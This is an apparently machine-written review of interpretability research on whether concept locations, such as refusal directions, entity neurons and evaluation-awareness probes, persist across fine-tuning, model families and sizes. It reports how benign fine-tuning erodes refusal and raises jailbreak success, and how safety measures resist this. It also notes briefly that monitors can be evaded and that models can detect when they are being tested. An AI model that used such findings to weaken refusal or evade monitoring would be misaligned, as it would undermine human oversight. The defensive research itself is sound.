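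Confidence doesn't fit the rule either. Entropy neurons help control how confident a model is. Post-training changes that confidence, but Du and colleagues found nearly the same entropy neurons before and after, with nearly the same weights. They conclude that these neurons don't explain the change. A behaviour can therefore change while a known mechanism for controlling it stays the same, and someone monitoring only that mechanism would miss the change.

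I think a better predictor of whether a concept's location changes is whether the new training affects that concept. Pretraining keeps changing the representations it created, as the turnover among heads and the slow rotation of directions show. Post-training contains many examples of refusal but probably few that require a new representation of where Paris is, which would explain why refusal moved and facts stayed.

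Du and colleagues come closest to testing this, using facts that appear in the SFT data. The locations of these facts were just as stable as those of other facts, with correlations of about 0.997 for Llama. This shows that merely mentioning a fact in fine-tuning doesn't change its location. However, the base model probably knew most of these facts already, so fine-tuning would have had little to change.

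Fine-tuning a base model to label true statements FALSE and false ones TRUE could separate the two explanations. If a concept's age protects it, the truthfulness direction should stay where it was, and only the way the model turns it into an answer should change. If training pressure matters instead, the direction itself may move. The pressure explanation also implies that a refusal direction from a finished chat model isn't safe to reuse indefinitely, because later fine-tuning could shift it again.

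## Does the refusal direction survive later fine-tuning?

A base model's refusal direction works poorly in some of the chat models built on it. Most developers, though, start with a finished chat model and fine-tune it on their own data, such as medical questions. The model may then refuse harmful requests less often, even if the data contain nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer (the attack success rate) rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

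This training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, attack success was only 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000.

### Three changes that look alike from outside

If a fine-tuned model refuses less, its refusal direction may have changed in one or more of these ways.

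- *The direction rotates.* Researchers compute the difference of means again in the fine-tuned model and take its cosine similarity with the original, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If refusal involves several directions, they measure the overlap between the old and new subspaces instead.
- *Harmful requests project less strongly onto the direction.* The measure is the average of activation · *r* over harmful requests, where *r* is the original direction scaled to length 1.
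- *The layer where the direction works best moves.* To detect this, researchers repeat the search over layers and compare the winners.

The cosine and the projection can change independently. Suppose activations have only two components, and harmless requests average (0, 0) while harmful ones average (10, 0). If fine-tuning moves the harmful average to (5, 0), the cosine stays at 1 but the projection halves. If it moves the average to (10, 8), the projection stays at 10 but the cosine falls to 0.78. If it instead subtracts 3 from the first component of every activation, the harmful projection falls to 7, even though the gap between harmful and harmless requests hasn't changed. The best layer can change even when the cosine and projection don't, if later layers start responding differently to the same activations.

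Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions is a strong resemblance. But a cosine below 1 may just reflect the choice of prompts used to estimate the directions. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that re-estimating a refusal direction in the same model on resampled prompts usually gave cosines above 0.9, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of post-trained Qwen3-8B models. In those layers, a cosine of 0.75 between the directions found before and after fine-tuning would not be evidence that the direction had changed.

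### Drift on ordinary data

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked how the refusal direction rotated during fine-tuning. (This is a different team from the Du and colleagues who compared base and chat models.) They used LoRA to fine-tune the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples, for ten passes through the data. At successive checkpoints, they recomputed the direction in every layer from activations at the last token of the prompt.

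The refusal direction moved steadily away from the original in all three models, with the largest shift in the first pass. The drift grew with depth in the two Llama models, while in Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers but also strong in the deep ones.

To test whether drift contributes to the loss of safety, Du, Fan and colleagues added a projection constraint to the training objective:

total loss = task loss + α × sum over layers and answer tokens of |current projection − original projection|.

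Both projections are onto the original refusal direction, and the activations come from the training examples. The constraint therefore discourages activations for ordinary answers from moving along the original direction. It also reduced the refusal direction's rotation, especially in deep layers, although it doesn't directly require a newly computed direction to match the original.

A light constraint (α of 0.1 or 0.2) did not impair task learning. Values of 1 or 2 protected refusal better but held back learning, so Du, Fan and colleagues also tried training first for some extra passes with a strong constraint, then training normally. The Llama models needed about four of these extra passes and Qwen2 about sixteen. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the data roughly halved the number needed.

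The table lists attack success first and accuracy on the reasoning task second. Attack success is an average over two sets of direct harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal).

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
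| Light constraint throughout | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
| Strong constraint at the start | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
| Strong constraint at the start, plus safety examples | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

The constraint clearly helps and barely reduces task performance, but much of the improvement in the last row comes from the safety examples. On Llama 2, these examples alone reduced attack success to 35.3%. On Llama 3, the light constraint made little difference, and a rival method called SWAT did better than the strong constraint, with an attack success rate of 31.4%. SWAT shifts more of the early learning onto parts of the model where changes do little harm to safety, and it has no term for the refusal direction.

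Du, Fan and colleagues also applied the light constraint to the last layer alone. Attack success on Llama 2 was then 48.3%, compared with 28.8% when they constrained every layer, and the pattern was the same in the other two models. Protecting the direction only at the last layer would therefore have lost much of the benefit.

### Refusal as a cone of directions

A single direction may miss part of the change if refusal depends on several. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, build on earlier evidence that it does. They represent refusal at a given layer as a cone, meaning all the vectors obtained by adding up a few basis directions with weights of zero or more. To compare the subspaces that these directions span before and after training, they calculate

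drift = 1 − average cosine of the angles between the two subspaces.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, drift rose from 0 to 0.31 over 1,000 training steps, the same value as if every direction in the subspace had turned by about 46 degrees. The average projection of harmful requests onto the original subspace fell to 68% of its initial value, while attack success rose from 7% to 41%. Activations within the cone also became uneven. Four basis directions had each carried a 24% to 26% share, but after training one carried 46%. A measure of subspace overlap would not detect this change, because the subspace could stay the same while activations became concentrated on one side of it.

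These measurements come from an analysis of fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, so they don't measure how much the cone drifts when a model is fine-tuned on ordinary data. Asif and Amiri also report that "alignment" with the cone fell from 0.91 to 0.63, but this adds less independent evidence than it seems to, because their formula for alignment reduces to the projected length divided by the activation's total length. Unless total length changes, alignment and projection have to fall together.

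Drift was largest at layer 16 of the five layers measured (0.31, versus 0.21 at layer 8 and 0.22 at layer 24), whereas Du, Fan and colleagues saw drift increase steadily with depth in other Llama models. The studies also used different training data, fine-tuning methods and definitions of drift, so there is no reason yet to treat any one layer as the place where refusal drifts.

RefusalGuard, their remedy, freezes the model and learns small edits to its activations at selected layers. It penalizes only the part of each edit that lies in the original refusal subspace, and leaves the rest free for learning the task. The penalty's weight, λ, controls the trade-off:

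| λ | Drift | Projection | Attack success | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.31 | 0.68 | 41% | 0.781 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 17% | 0.776 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 12% | 0.772 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 7% | 0.749 |

Asif and Amiri also tested the remedy on ordinary data. After LoRA training on medical exam questions, attack success for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 33% to 38% on three benchmarks. With RefusalGuard, it was 4% to 5%, and accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5%, compared with 79.2% for LoRA. Results were similar for school mathematics and general instructions. However, LoRA changes the model's weights while RefusalGuard edits its activations, so some of the benefit may come from this gentler form of training rather than from the penalty. The λ table avoids this problem because only the penalty differs between its rows.

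### The original direction can work at a new layer

If fine-tuning has already weakened refusal, a developer can extract a new direction or reuse the old one. There is some evidence that old directions stay useful. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that trains several refusal directions into a model in successive stages. Directions from different stages still worked in the final checkpoints. When directions were added one at a time, four to six per model reduced compliance with harmless requests below 80%, and two or three reduced it below 10%. But this training was meant to strengthen refusal, so it is an easier test than fine-tuning on unrelated data.

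In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the refusal direction in Llama-2-7b-chat with the one in a public medical fine-tune of that model. In each model, they searched for the layer and prompt token whose direction had the strongest effect on refusal. They found it at layer 14 and the last token in the original model, and at layer 13 and the fifth-last token in the medical model.

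They then strengthened each direction at each of the two layers by changing the layer's output weights, so that

new output = old output + α (*r* · old output) *r*.

This amplifies whatever the layer already writes along the direction. The table shows attack success on two tests. One is GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimized string of text to the request. The other changes the sampling settings and omits the chat format.

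| Direction | Layer | GCG | Changed sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 31% | 18.4% |
| Original | 13 (new) | 4% | 10.8% |
| Original | 14 (old) | 20% | 11.6% |
| Re-extracted | 13 (new) | 25% | 16.4% |
| Re-extracted | 14 (old) | 27% | 18.6% |

The best combination was the original direction at the new layer, layer 13. The direction kept its effect without any conversion, but its best layer seems to have changed from 14 to 13. A developer who assumed that direction and layer must transfer together would have tried only the original direction at layer 14 and the re-extracted direction at layer 13, and would have missed most of the benefit against GCG.

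The evidence about the direction is stronger than the evidence that fine-tuning changed the best layer for strengthening it. Moving the original direction from layer 14 to layer 13 made a large difference on GCG but hardly any on the sampling test. Chhabra and colleagues also didn't try both layers in the original chat model. Layer 13 may already have been the better choice there, because the layer that yields the best direction isn't necessarily the best one to strengthen it in. If so, fine-tuning didn't change the best layer.

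The comparison between directions is also confounded. The re-extracted direction comes from a different token, so its poor results may be due to the token rather than to fine-tuning. Further measurements by Chhabra and colleagues suggest this. At the last token before the answer begins, strengthening the original direction affected harmful requests much more than harmless ones. At the fifth-last token, neither direction was very selective. Strengthening a direction re-extracted from the last token of the medical model would separate the two explanations.

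The refusal signal weakened in the medical model, and its direction may also have turned. Chhabra and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests were less separated whether they projected them onto the original direction, the re-extracted one or a fresh difference of means. Layer 13 also wrote about a quarter less along the original and re-extracted directions. Almost none of this loss came from changes to layer 13's own output weights, so it must have come from the inputs that earlier layers supplied. Inspecting only the weights at layer 13 would have missed this cause.

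In four other fine-tunes, the selected layer or token also changed. In a medical version of Gemma-2-9B, the layer moved from 31 to 21 and the token stayed the same. In a finance version, only the token changed. The search compared candidates on only 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, so some of these changes may be between nearly tied candidates, where another sample of prompts would have led to a different choice.

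The full repair method, SPECTRA, strengthens the original direction at the new layer, but only within the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful requests. It reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 31% to 6% in the medical Llama model and from 66% to 1% in the finance version of Gemma, but only from 62% to 47% in a finance version of Llama. Scores on tests in each model's own field changed by at most 3.3 percentage points, and refusals of harmless requests by at most 1.3. The original direction was thus useful in all five fine-tunes, but the evidence that it beats a re-extracted one comes from one model.

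### Does drift cause the loss of safety?

Drift and attack success rise together during training, but this is weak evidence that drift makes attacks succeed, because almost anything that accumulates during training would rise with them. The constraints give better evidence because they limit drift directly, and they show that restricting movement along refusal directions protects refusal. Restricting any other directions might also help, though, by limiting how far the model can change. Neither Du, Fan and colleagues nor Asif and Amiri report testing the same penalty on random directions.

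*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) suggests that this control matters. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, then removed part of the resulting weight change. Removing the part that lay in a supposed safety subspace made the models less harmful, but removing a random part of the same size did so at a similar rate and reduced accuracy less. This shows that a generic restriction can reduce harmfulness much as a targeted one does, but it doesn't refute methods that protect a few directions in activation space, because the subspaces tested came from weights and were often very large.

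A competing explanation is that refusal survives but a stronger tendency to comply overrides it. Guo and colleagues decoded the activations at each layer as if they were the model's final output. In the fine-tuned Llama model, refusal words still became more likely through the middle and late layers, but compliance words rose earlier and ended up more likely. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful and harmless requests stayed clearly separable in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after ordinary fine-tuning. Projections onto a "harmfulness" direction barely changed, while projections onto a "compliance" direction rose considerably.

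This appears to contradict the drift results, partly because papers give different names to similar directions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compute their harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless prompts at the last prompt token, which is nearly the same method that Du, Fan and colleagues use for refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the two concepts have distinct directions, and that even fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions hardly affects its internal judgement of harmfulness. A study that measures one direction and calls it the other could easily reach the wrong conclusion about which survived. The results may also be compatible because a direction can rotate while projections onto the old one stay the same, as in the example of (10, 8).

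As causal evidence for their account, Guo and colleagues report that copying the final layer's activation from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, just before the first word of the answer, restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. But only a normalization step and the conversion to words come after that layer, so the copy carries over almost the whole decision, and the result is compatible with drift in any earlier layer.

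They also found that, after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. This would make sense if most of the refusal mechanism were intact, but it could also mean that refusal is easy to learn from scratch. Giving the same ten examples to a base model would help distinguish between these explanations.

A more direct test of drift would compare how far the refusal direction rotated with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, since the same 100 Alpaca examples did far less damage to safety with LoRA. If the direction had rotated about as far in both models, rotation alone couldn't explain the loss of safety. If it had rotated only in the fully fine-tuned model, that would support the drift explanation, though full fine-tuning changes much else in the model too.

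## Do language models of other sizes and families keep concepts in the same place?

A model of another size or family starts from new random weights, so nobody should expect a concept to keep its exact address. The concept might still sit at a similar relative depth, the same method might find it again, or the same intervention might still work. (Separately trained models could also learn the same features in different places, which is a question for other methods.)

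### Entity cells in seven models

Yona and colleagues provide the most useful evidence because they applied the same procedure to models increasingly different from the one where it worked best. They searched for entity cells, which are single MLP neurons that each respond to one person, place or thing. Using the same 200 well-known names each time, they searched Qwen2.5-7B, its instruct version, the newer Qwen3-8B, and four models from other families (OLMo-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B).

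To find the cell for Donald Trump, they gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeded that neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. A neuron's stability score is then

stability = (mean z-score)² / (standard deviation of its z-scores across the prompts).

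The candidate cell is the neuron with the highest score in the network. A neuron with z-scores of 8, 10 and 12 gets a score of 50. One with z-scores of 0, 10 and 20 has the same mean but gets only 10, because its response depends on the wording. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ranking covered all 28 layers, but 99% of the candidates were in the first six.

Yona and colleagues then ran two causal tests. In the suppression test, they multiplied the candidate's activation by a factor lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is normal and 0 is roughly the model's recall for an unfamiliar name. Suppressing the Obama neuron cut recall of facts about Obama to 0.12 but left recall about Trump at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed the test, meaning that suppression clearly impaired recall for the cell's own entity without disrupting the model generally.

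They describe this as evidence that the cells are necessary for recall. But multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 does more than remove its contribution, since it adds the opposite vector at three times the usual strength. Setting the activation to zero would test necessity more strictly, and might have less effect if other neurons supply the same information.

The second test is the injection at "X" described earlier. An entity passed if injecting its cell gave the correct answer at least 30% of the probability it has when the real name is present. This percentage also had to be at least 5 points higher than with no injection and with another entity's cell injected (the wrong-cell control). In Qwen2.5-7B, 75 of the 131 trusted cells (those that had passed the suppression test) also passed this one.

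### How the results weaken with distance

The instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its cells passed the suppression test. We would expect this from a model that inherited its weights from the base model.

The agreement on 190 entities also eases a concern about the stability score. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and Qwen2.5-7B has over half a million MLP neurons. With two prompts, a neuron with z-scores of 2.00 and 2.02 would score about 290, far above the neuron with z-scores of 8, 10 and 12, just because two weak activations happened to be nearly equal. But fine-tuning shifts activations slightly, so few such coincidences would remain after it. The agreement therefore suggests that most of the top neurons in Qwen2.5-7B did not rank highest by chance. No similar check exists for the other families.

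In Qwen3-8B, the candidates were again mostly in early layers, but at other addresses:

| Entity | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | layer 2, neuron 10941 | layer 0, neuron 2883 |
| Donald Trump | layer 1, neuron 11948 | layer 3, neuron 9290 |
| Paris | layer 1, neuron 231 | layer 2, neuron 10547 |
| London | layer 2, neuron 17407 | layer 0, neuron 3037 |
| Beijing | layer 2, neuron 9567 | layer 4, neuron 5431 |
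| Tokyo | layer 1, neuron 188 | layer 3, neuron 223 |

The neuron numbers were bound to differ between the two models, but the layer also differs for all six names. The order of the names changes too, with London after Paris in the older model and before it in the newer one. The two models therefore match in little more than having these names in early layers.

The causal effects were weaker too. Only 42 entities remained for the injection test in Qwen3-8B, compared with 79 in Qwen2.5-7B. These are entities whose cell passed the suppression test and about which the model could answer a question when given the real name. Comparing the 42 with the 131 above would exaggerate the drop. Yona and colleagues also found the Obama and Trump comparison noisy in Qwen3-8B and illustrated suppression with London and Paris instead, a favourable example because it gave a cleaner separation.

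Outside the Qwen models, far fewer cells passed:

| Model | Passed suppression | Of these, passed injection | Passed both, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 (57%) | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 (62%) | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 (36%) | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 (13%) | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 (13%) | 2.5% |

OLMo falls behind Qwen2.5-7B because so few of its cells passed the suppression test. Those that did were at least as likely to pass the injection test as those in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama and Mistral, most of the trusted cells also failed the injection test, so suppressing a neuron could impair recall even though activating it couldn't restore recall. This might happen if a name's representation depended on many neurons, none of which is enough alone.

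The suppression test may be somewhat unfair to the other families. Yona and colleagues list an early-layer location among the checks a cell had to pass, so a cell could fail for being in a deeper layer. They emphasize in the abstract that the neurons cluster mostly in early layers in all seven models, but they add in the appendix that the candidates in the four non-Qwen models were generally spread over more layers and shifted deeper. Someone who read only the abstract and searched the first six layers of Llama might miss many of its candidates.

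The candidates in other families were also more sensitive to spelling. When Yona and colleagues misspelled a name, abbreviated it or wrote it in another script, they found the same top neuron in 30% to 50% of cases, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, most variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. A monitor that relies on one neuron to detect mentions of a person would therefore be easier to evade in Llama or Mistral.

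All of these figures come from popular entities, and a model may represent obscure people differently. Tuning the injection strength for each entity inflates the results, but the same tuning was possible in every model, so it can't explain why Llama and Mistral did so much worse. The abstract suggests architecture as the cause, and the discussion of limitations suggests the mix of training data. The cause is still unknown because the families differ in both.

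### Factual recall in other transformer families

An entity cell is a very narrow target, and a coarser localization may transfer better. Meng and colleagues traced factual recall in GPT models to MLPs at the last token of the subject's name. Choe and colleagues repeated and extended this work on 17 models: five from the GPT family, four based on Llama and eight based on Qwen. The Llama and Qwen groups include models that DeepSeek fine-tuned by distillation (training on another model's outputs). These mostly resembled their base models, so the study amounts to fewer than 17 independent tests.

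They used three interventions on facts that the models recalled correctly. *Restoration* is Meng and colleagues' causal tracing. *Severing* starts from a restored state but holds either attention or the MLPs at their corrupted values, to measure how much of the recovery depends on them. *Knockout* zeroes the output of attention or the MLPs in five consecutive layers and counts how many of the model's top 50 predicted tokens still relate to the subject.

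Restoration experiments showed the familiar early MLP effect in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, early attention also had a large effect, which was concentrated in the fourth layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Knockout experiments supported this difference, since blocking early attention in most Qwen models removed many tokens related to the subject.

Severing gave a very different picture. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where the restoration effect was most concentrated and measured how much of that effect disappeared:

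| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, the MLPs matter most in all four models, and attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues argue that severing understates the role of attention, because information can take another route when one is blocked. This is plausible, but it makes the claimed difference between families depend on which intervention we trust.

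A similar conflict appeared earlier in GPT-J. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a strong restoration effect in the earliest attention layers at the last token of the subject, but also that severing attention barely changed recall. The paper suggests that attention gathers the tokens of a name into one representation, and the MLPs then recall facts about it. If so, Qwen might differ from GPT-2 mainly in how it combines the tokens of a name.

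Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration experiment with 100 single-token subjects, which need no assembling. Qwen2.5-1.5B still showed a stronger early attention effect than the GPT models, so assembling names from several tokens can't be the whole explanation.

A model's family doesn't fully predict the pattern either. In GPT-2 Large, restoring early attention also had a considerable effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, knockout experiments suggested that early attention matters, even though restoring attention had no clear effect. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP width, number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these features correctly separated the models by recall pattern. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B has wider MLPs than either Qwen2.5-1.5B or GPT-2 XL, but its recall pattern resembles GPT-2 XL's.

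A five-layer knockout covers nearly a third of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, but only about a tenth of GPT-2 XL, which has 48. Some differences between sizes may therefore come from the share of layers the knockout covers.

Choe and colleagues recommend that edits to Qwen models target attention more than MLPs. However, they didn't test any edits, and their severing results suggest that editing the MLPs may still work. A developer moving an editing method from GPT-2 to Qwen would have reason to try both.

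### Facts in Mamba, a model without attention

Mamba is a family of language models with neither attention nor MLPs. A Mamba model reads text in order and keeps a fixed-size summary, called the state, which it updates at every token. Each layer has the same two paths. One carries information forward from earlier tokens, and the other, called the gate, controls how much of that information gets through. An output matrix then writes the result to the residual stream.

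Mamba has no counterpart to "the MLP in layer 15" of a transformer, but researchers can still test which tokens and depths matter when it recalls a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size. They copied activations from a prompt about one person, such as Michael Jordan, into the same prompt about another, such as Pelé, and checked whether the answer changed from soccer to basketball.

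Across 400 facts, the same two places stood out in Mamba as in transformers: the last token of the subject's name in early to middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in later layers. In transformers, the MLPs have strong effects at the subject's name and little effect at the end of the prompt, but Sen Sharma and colleagues found no component of Mamba's layers that specializes in this way. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak.

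ROME, which Meng and colleagues developed to rewrite one MLP matrix in GPT, also worked on three matrices in Mamba's blocks. Edits to any of the three could insert a new fact at a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output matrix worked best. Edits to the gate, which looks most like an MLP on the architecture diagram, suddenly became less effective at some middle layers. A developer who matched components by their apparent role would therefore have chosen a less reliable place to edit.

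In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) blocked the flow of information between particular tokens in two generations of Mamba, the related Falcon-Mamba, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. In every model, blocking the flow from the subject's name to the last token of the prompt made the right answer less likely, and the effect was strongest somewhat past the middle of the network.

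Other routes differed between architectures. GPT-2 relied on the words that express the relation ("is owned by") in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models relied on them in later ones. Transformers, unlike Mamba, usually depended on the first token of the text.

One result suggests caution about the method. When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from passing information to itself in the final nine layers of the first-generation Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Removing information shouldn't have this effect. The intervention may put these layers into a state that never occurs in normal use. If so, the drops in probability there would also be hard to interpret. The shared effect of the subject's name is more convincing because it appears in earlier layers and in every model.

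Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest a reason for the similarity. A model that processes text from left to right can't identify a subject until the end of its name, and it has to use facts about that subject soon afterwards. The last token of the name is therefore a natural place to recall them, whatever kind of layers the model uses. If this explanation is right, the finding should transfer to any left-to-right language model, but not necessarily to one like BERT, which processes the whole sentence at once.

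### Training new knowledge at a chosen depth

The experiments so far concern where a model handles knowledge already in it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, asked where new knowledge is easiest to add. They compared LoRA adapters trained in only the early, middle or late part of a model, with each part covering a quarter of the layers.

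The models had to learn five kinds of material:

- an invented word ("daxel" means bird)
- an invented fact (the capital of a fictional country)
- a rule of behaviour (ask for the recipient if an email request doesn't name one)
- a cause and its effect (opening a valve lowers the temperature)
- a procedure whose steps must all be complete

Ramnauth and Scassellati scored acquisition on direct and reworded questions, transfer on new uses of the same material, and boundedness on cases where the model should not apply what it had learned.

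They first found the best depths in Llama-3.1-8B. Late adapters were much better than early ones for facts, with 63% transfer against 20%. Early adapters were best for acquiring new words. They then checked whether the main contrasts had the same direction in four other models. The table gives the differences in percentage points, and a positive value means the direction was the same as in Llama-3.1-8B.

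| Contrast | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words: early beats late (acquisition) | 20.8 | 17.9 | 5.2 | 12.9 | −47.7 |
| Facts: late beats early (transfer) | 48.7 | 39.8 | 63.3 | 7.8 | 37.8 |
| Behaviour: middle beats late (boundedness) | 23.3 | 25.1 | 16.4 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| Causes: middle beats early (transfer) | 2.7 | 16.2 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
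| Procedures: middle beats early (transfer) | 19.1 | 24.2 | 32.4 | 1.3 | 21.8 |

The contrasts for facts, behaviour and procedures kept their direction in all five models. The advantage of late adapters for facts is the most persuasive, since it is large in four of them. The result for causes is much less secure, because middle adapters led by 12.9 points in the main experiment on Llama but by only 2.7 points in the same model here. With three training runs per condition, differences of a few points mean little, so Gemma's 1.3-point difference for procedures hardly counts as a replication.

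New words are the clear exception. In Qwen2.5-14B, late adapters beat early ones by 47.7 points, which reverses the pattern in the other four models and is too large a gap to dismiss as noise. Qwen is also the biggest of the five models, so it isn't clear whether its family or its size explains the reversal.

Some of the variation may come from the amount of training. Ramnauth and Scassellati chose the number of examples for each task on Llama and used the same number for other models. On the causal task, Gemma's transfer score was only 16% even with adapters on all its layers, and training on more examples raised it to 57%. When a model has barely learned a task, its scores are weak evidence about which layers are best for learning it.

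The model accounted for an estimated 34% of the variation in the full pattern of results, and the kind of material for 25%. The rest came from combinations of the two and from differences between training runs. The kind of concept therefore helps to predict a good depth, though somewhat less than the model does.

These results favour late layers for facts, but they don't contradict the finding of early entity cells. An adapter shows where changing the weights is effective, which can be far from where the model first recognizes a name.

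### Does relative depth carry over to other sizes?

A simple rule for predicting where a concept will be in a larger model is to assume the same relative depth. Several results support a loose version of this rule. Endy and colleagues tested three sizes each of GPT-2 and both generations of Mamba, and found that information flow from the subject's name mattered most at similar relative depths in all of them. The smallest models looked different at first, because blocking nine layers disabled over a third of the network, but they resembled the larger ones more closely when the researchers blocked fewer layers. Tigges and colleagues also found that Pythia models of different sizes solved simple tasks with similar circuits.

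The most striking evidence against the rule concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, computed a difference of means at every layer of 11 models, using 203 pairs of prompts. Manek then tested how well each layer's direction separated 400 prompts from another dataset. In Qwen2.5, the best layer was at these relative depths:

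| Size | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth of best layer | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Separation at that layer (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

A monitor built for the 3B model and moved to the same relative depth in the 14B model would have been at the opposite end of the network from the best layer. Gemma 2's best layer also shifted, from relative depths of 0.89 and 0.98 in the two smaller sizes to 0.30 in the largest. In two small Llama 3.2 models, the best layer was near the middle.

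Manek's result for Qwen2.5-14B may come from a difference in vocabulary between the test prompts and the others, without any recognition of being tested. This explanation is simpler than Manek's suggestion that larger models may represent the evaluation context more abstractly and make it available earlier. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 means the first layer, and Manek recorded activations before that layer's attention. At this point, the model hasn't yet combined information across tokens, so each vector depends only on its own token. Manek's score averages over the prompt's tokens, so it could reflect only which tokens the prompt contained.

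Another reason the shift in Gemma is weak evidence is that even the best layer of the largest Gemma model barely separated the prompts, scoring 0.59 where chance is 0.5. These results show that the best layer for a probe can change dramatically with model size, but they don't establish that evaluation awareness itself moves.

The best layer can also vary because many layers are almost equally good. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports how well a detector could read 175 concepts at every layer of four models with 32 to 64 layers. Average scores were between 0.85 and 0.92, and the highest- and lowest-scoring layers within any one model differed by no more than 0.056. With differences this small, slight changes in the data could move the best layer a long way, so the scores across all layers are more informative than the best layer alone. In a separate test without concept labels, the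 number of concepts found varied with depth, with a low point between 22% and 33% of the way through all four models.

A concept can remain readable at every layer while its direction changes. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts through the layers of 29 base models. Henry divided each network into regions around the layers where a concept's positive and negative examples were most clearly separated, then compared the difference-of-means directions at the start and end of each region. Across the concepts' main regions, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.285, whereas estimation error alone would have left it at about 0.97. A direction taken from the wrong layer may therefore differ considerably from the intended one, even within the same model.

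Concepts had an average of 2.2 such regions per model, so there was often no single place to transfer. Henry proposed measuring just after a region ends, where the direction should have settled. But this layer did better than a control layer at a similar depth in only 263 of 493 cases, about what chance would produce. Settling therefore doesn't seem to mark a special layer that researchers could look for in each new model.

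Different methods can also give different depths within one model. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B chooses between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. A probe read this preference best at layer 26, the attention component with the largest causal effect was in layer 24, and steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. These layers span about a fifth of the 36-layer network. Comparing probe results from a small model with steering results from a large one could therefore make a concept appear to have moved, even if both models handled it at the same relative depth.

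Relative depth is still a sensible starting point for moving a steering intervention to another model. Layer 21 of 36 would correspond to layer 28 of 48, but the search should cover several layers on either side and measure the effect of steering instead of a probe's score.

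## Did locations found in early Stable Diffusion hold in later U-Net models?

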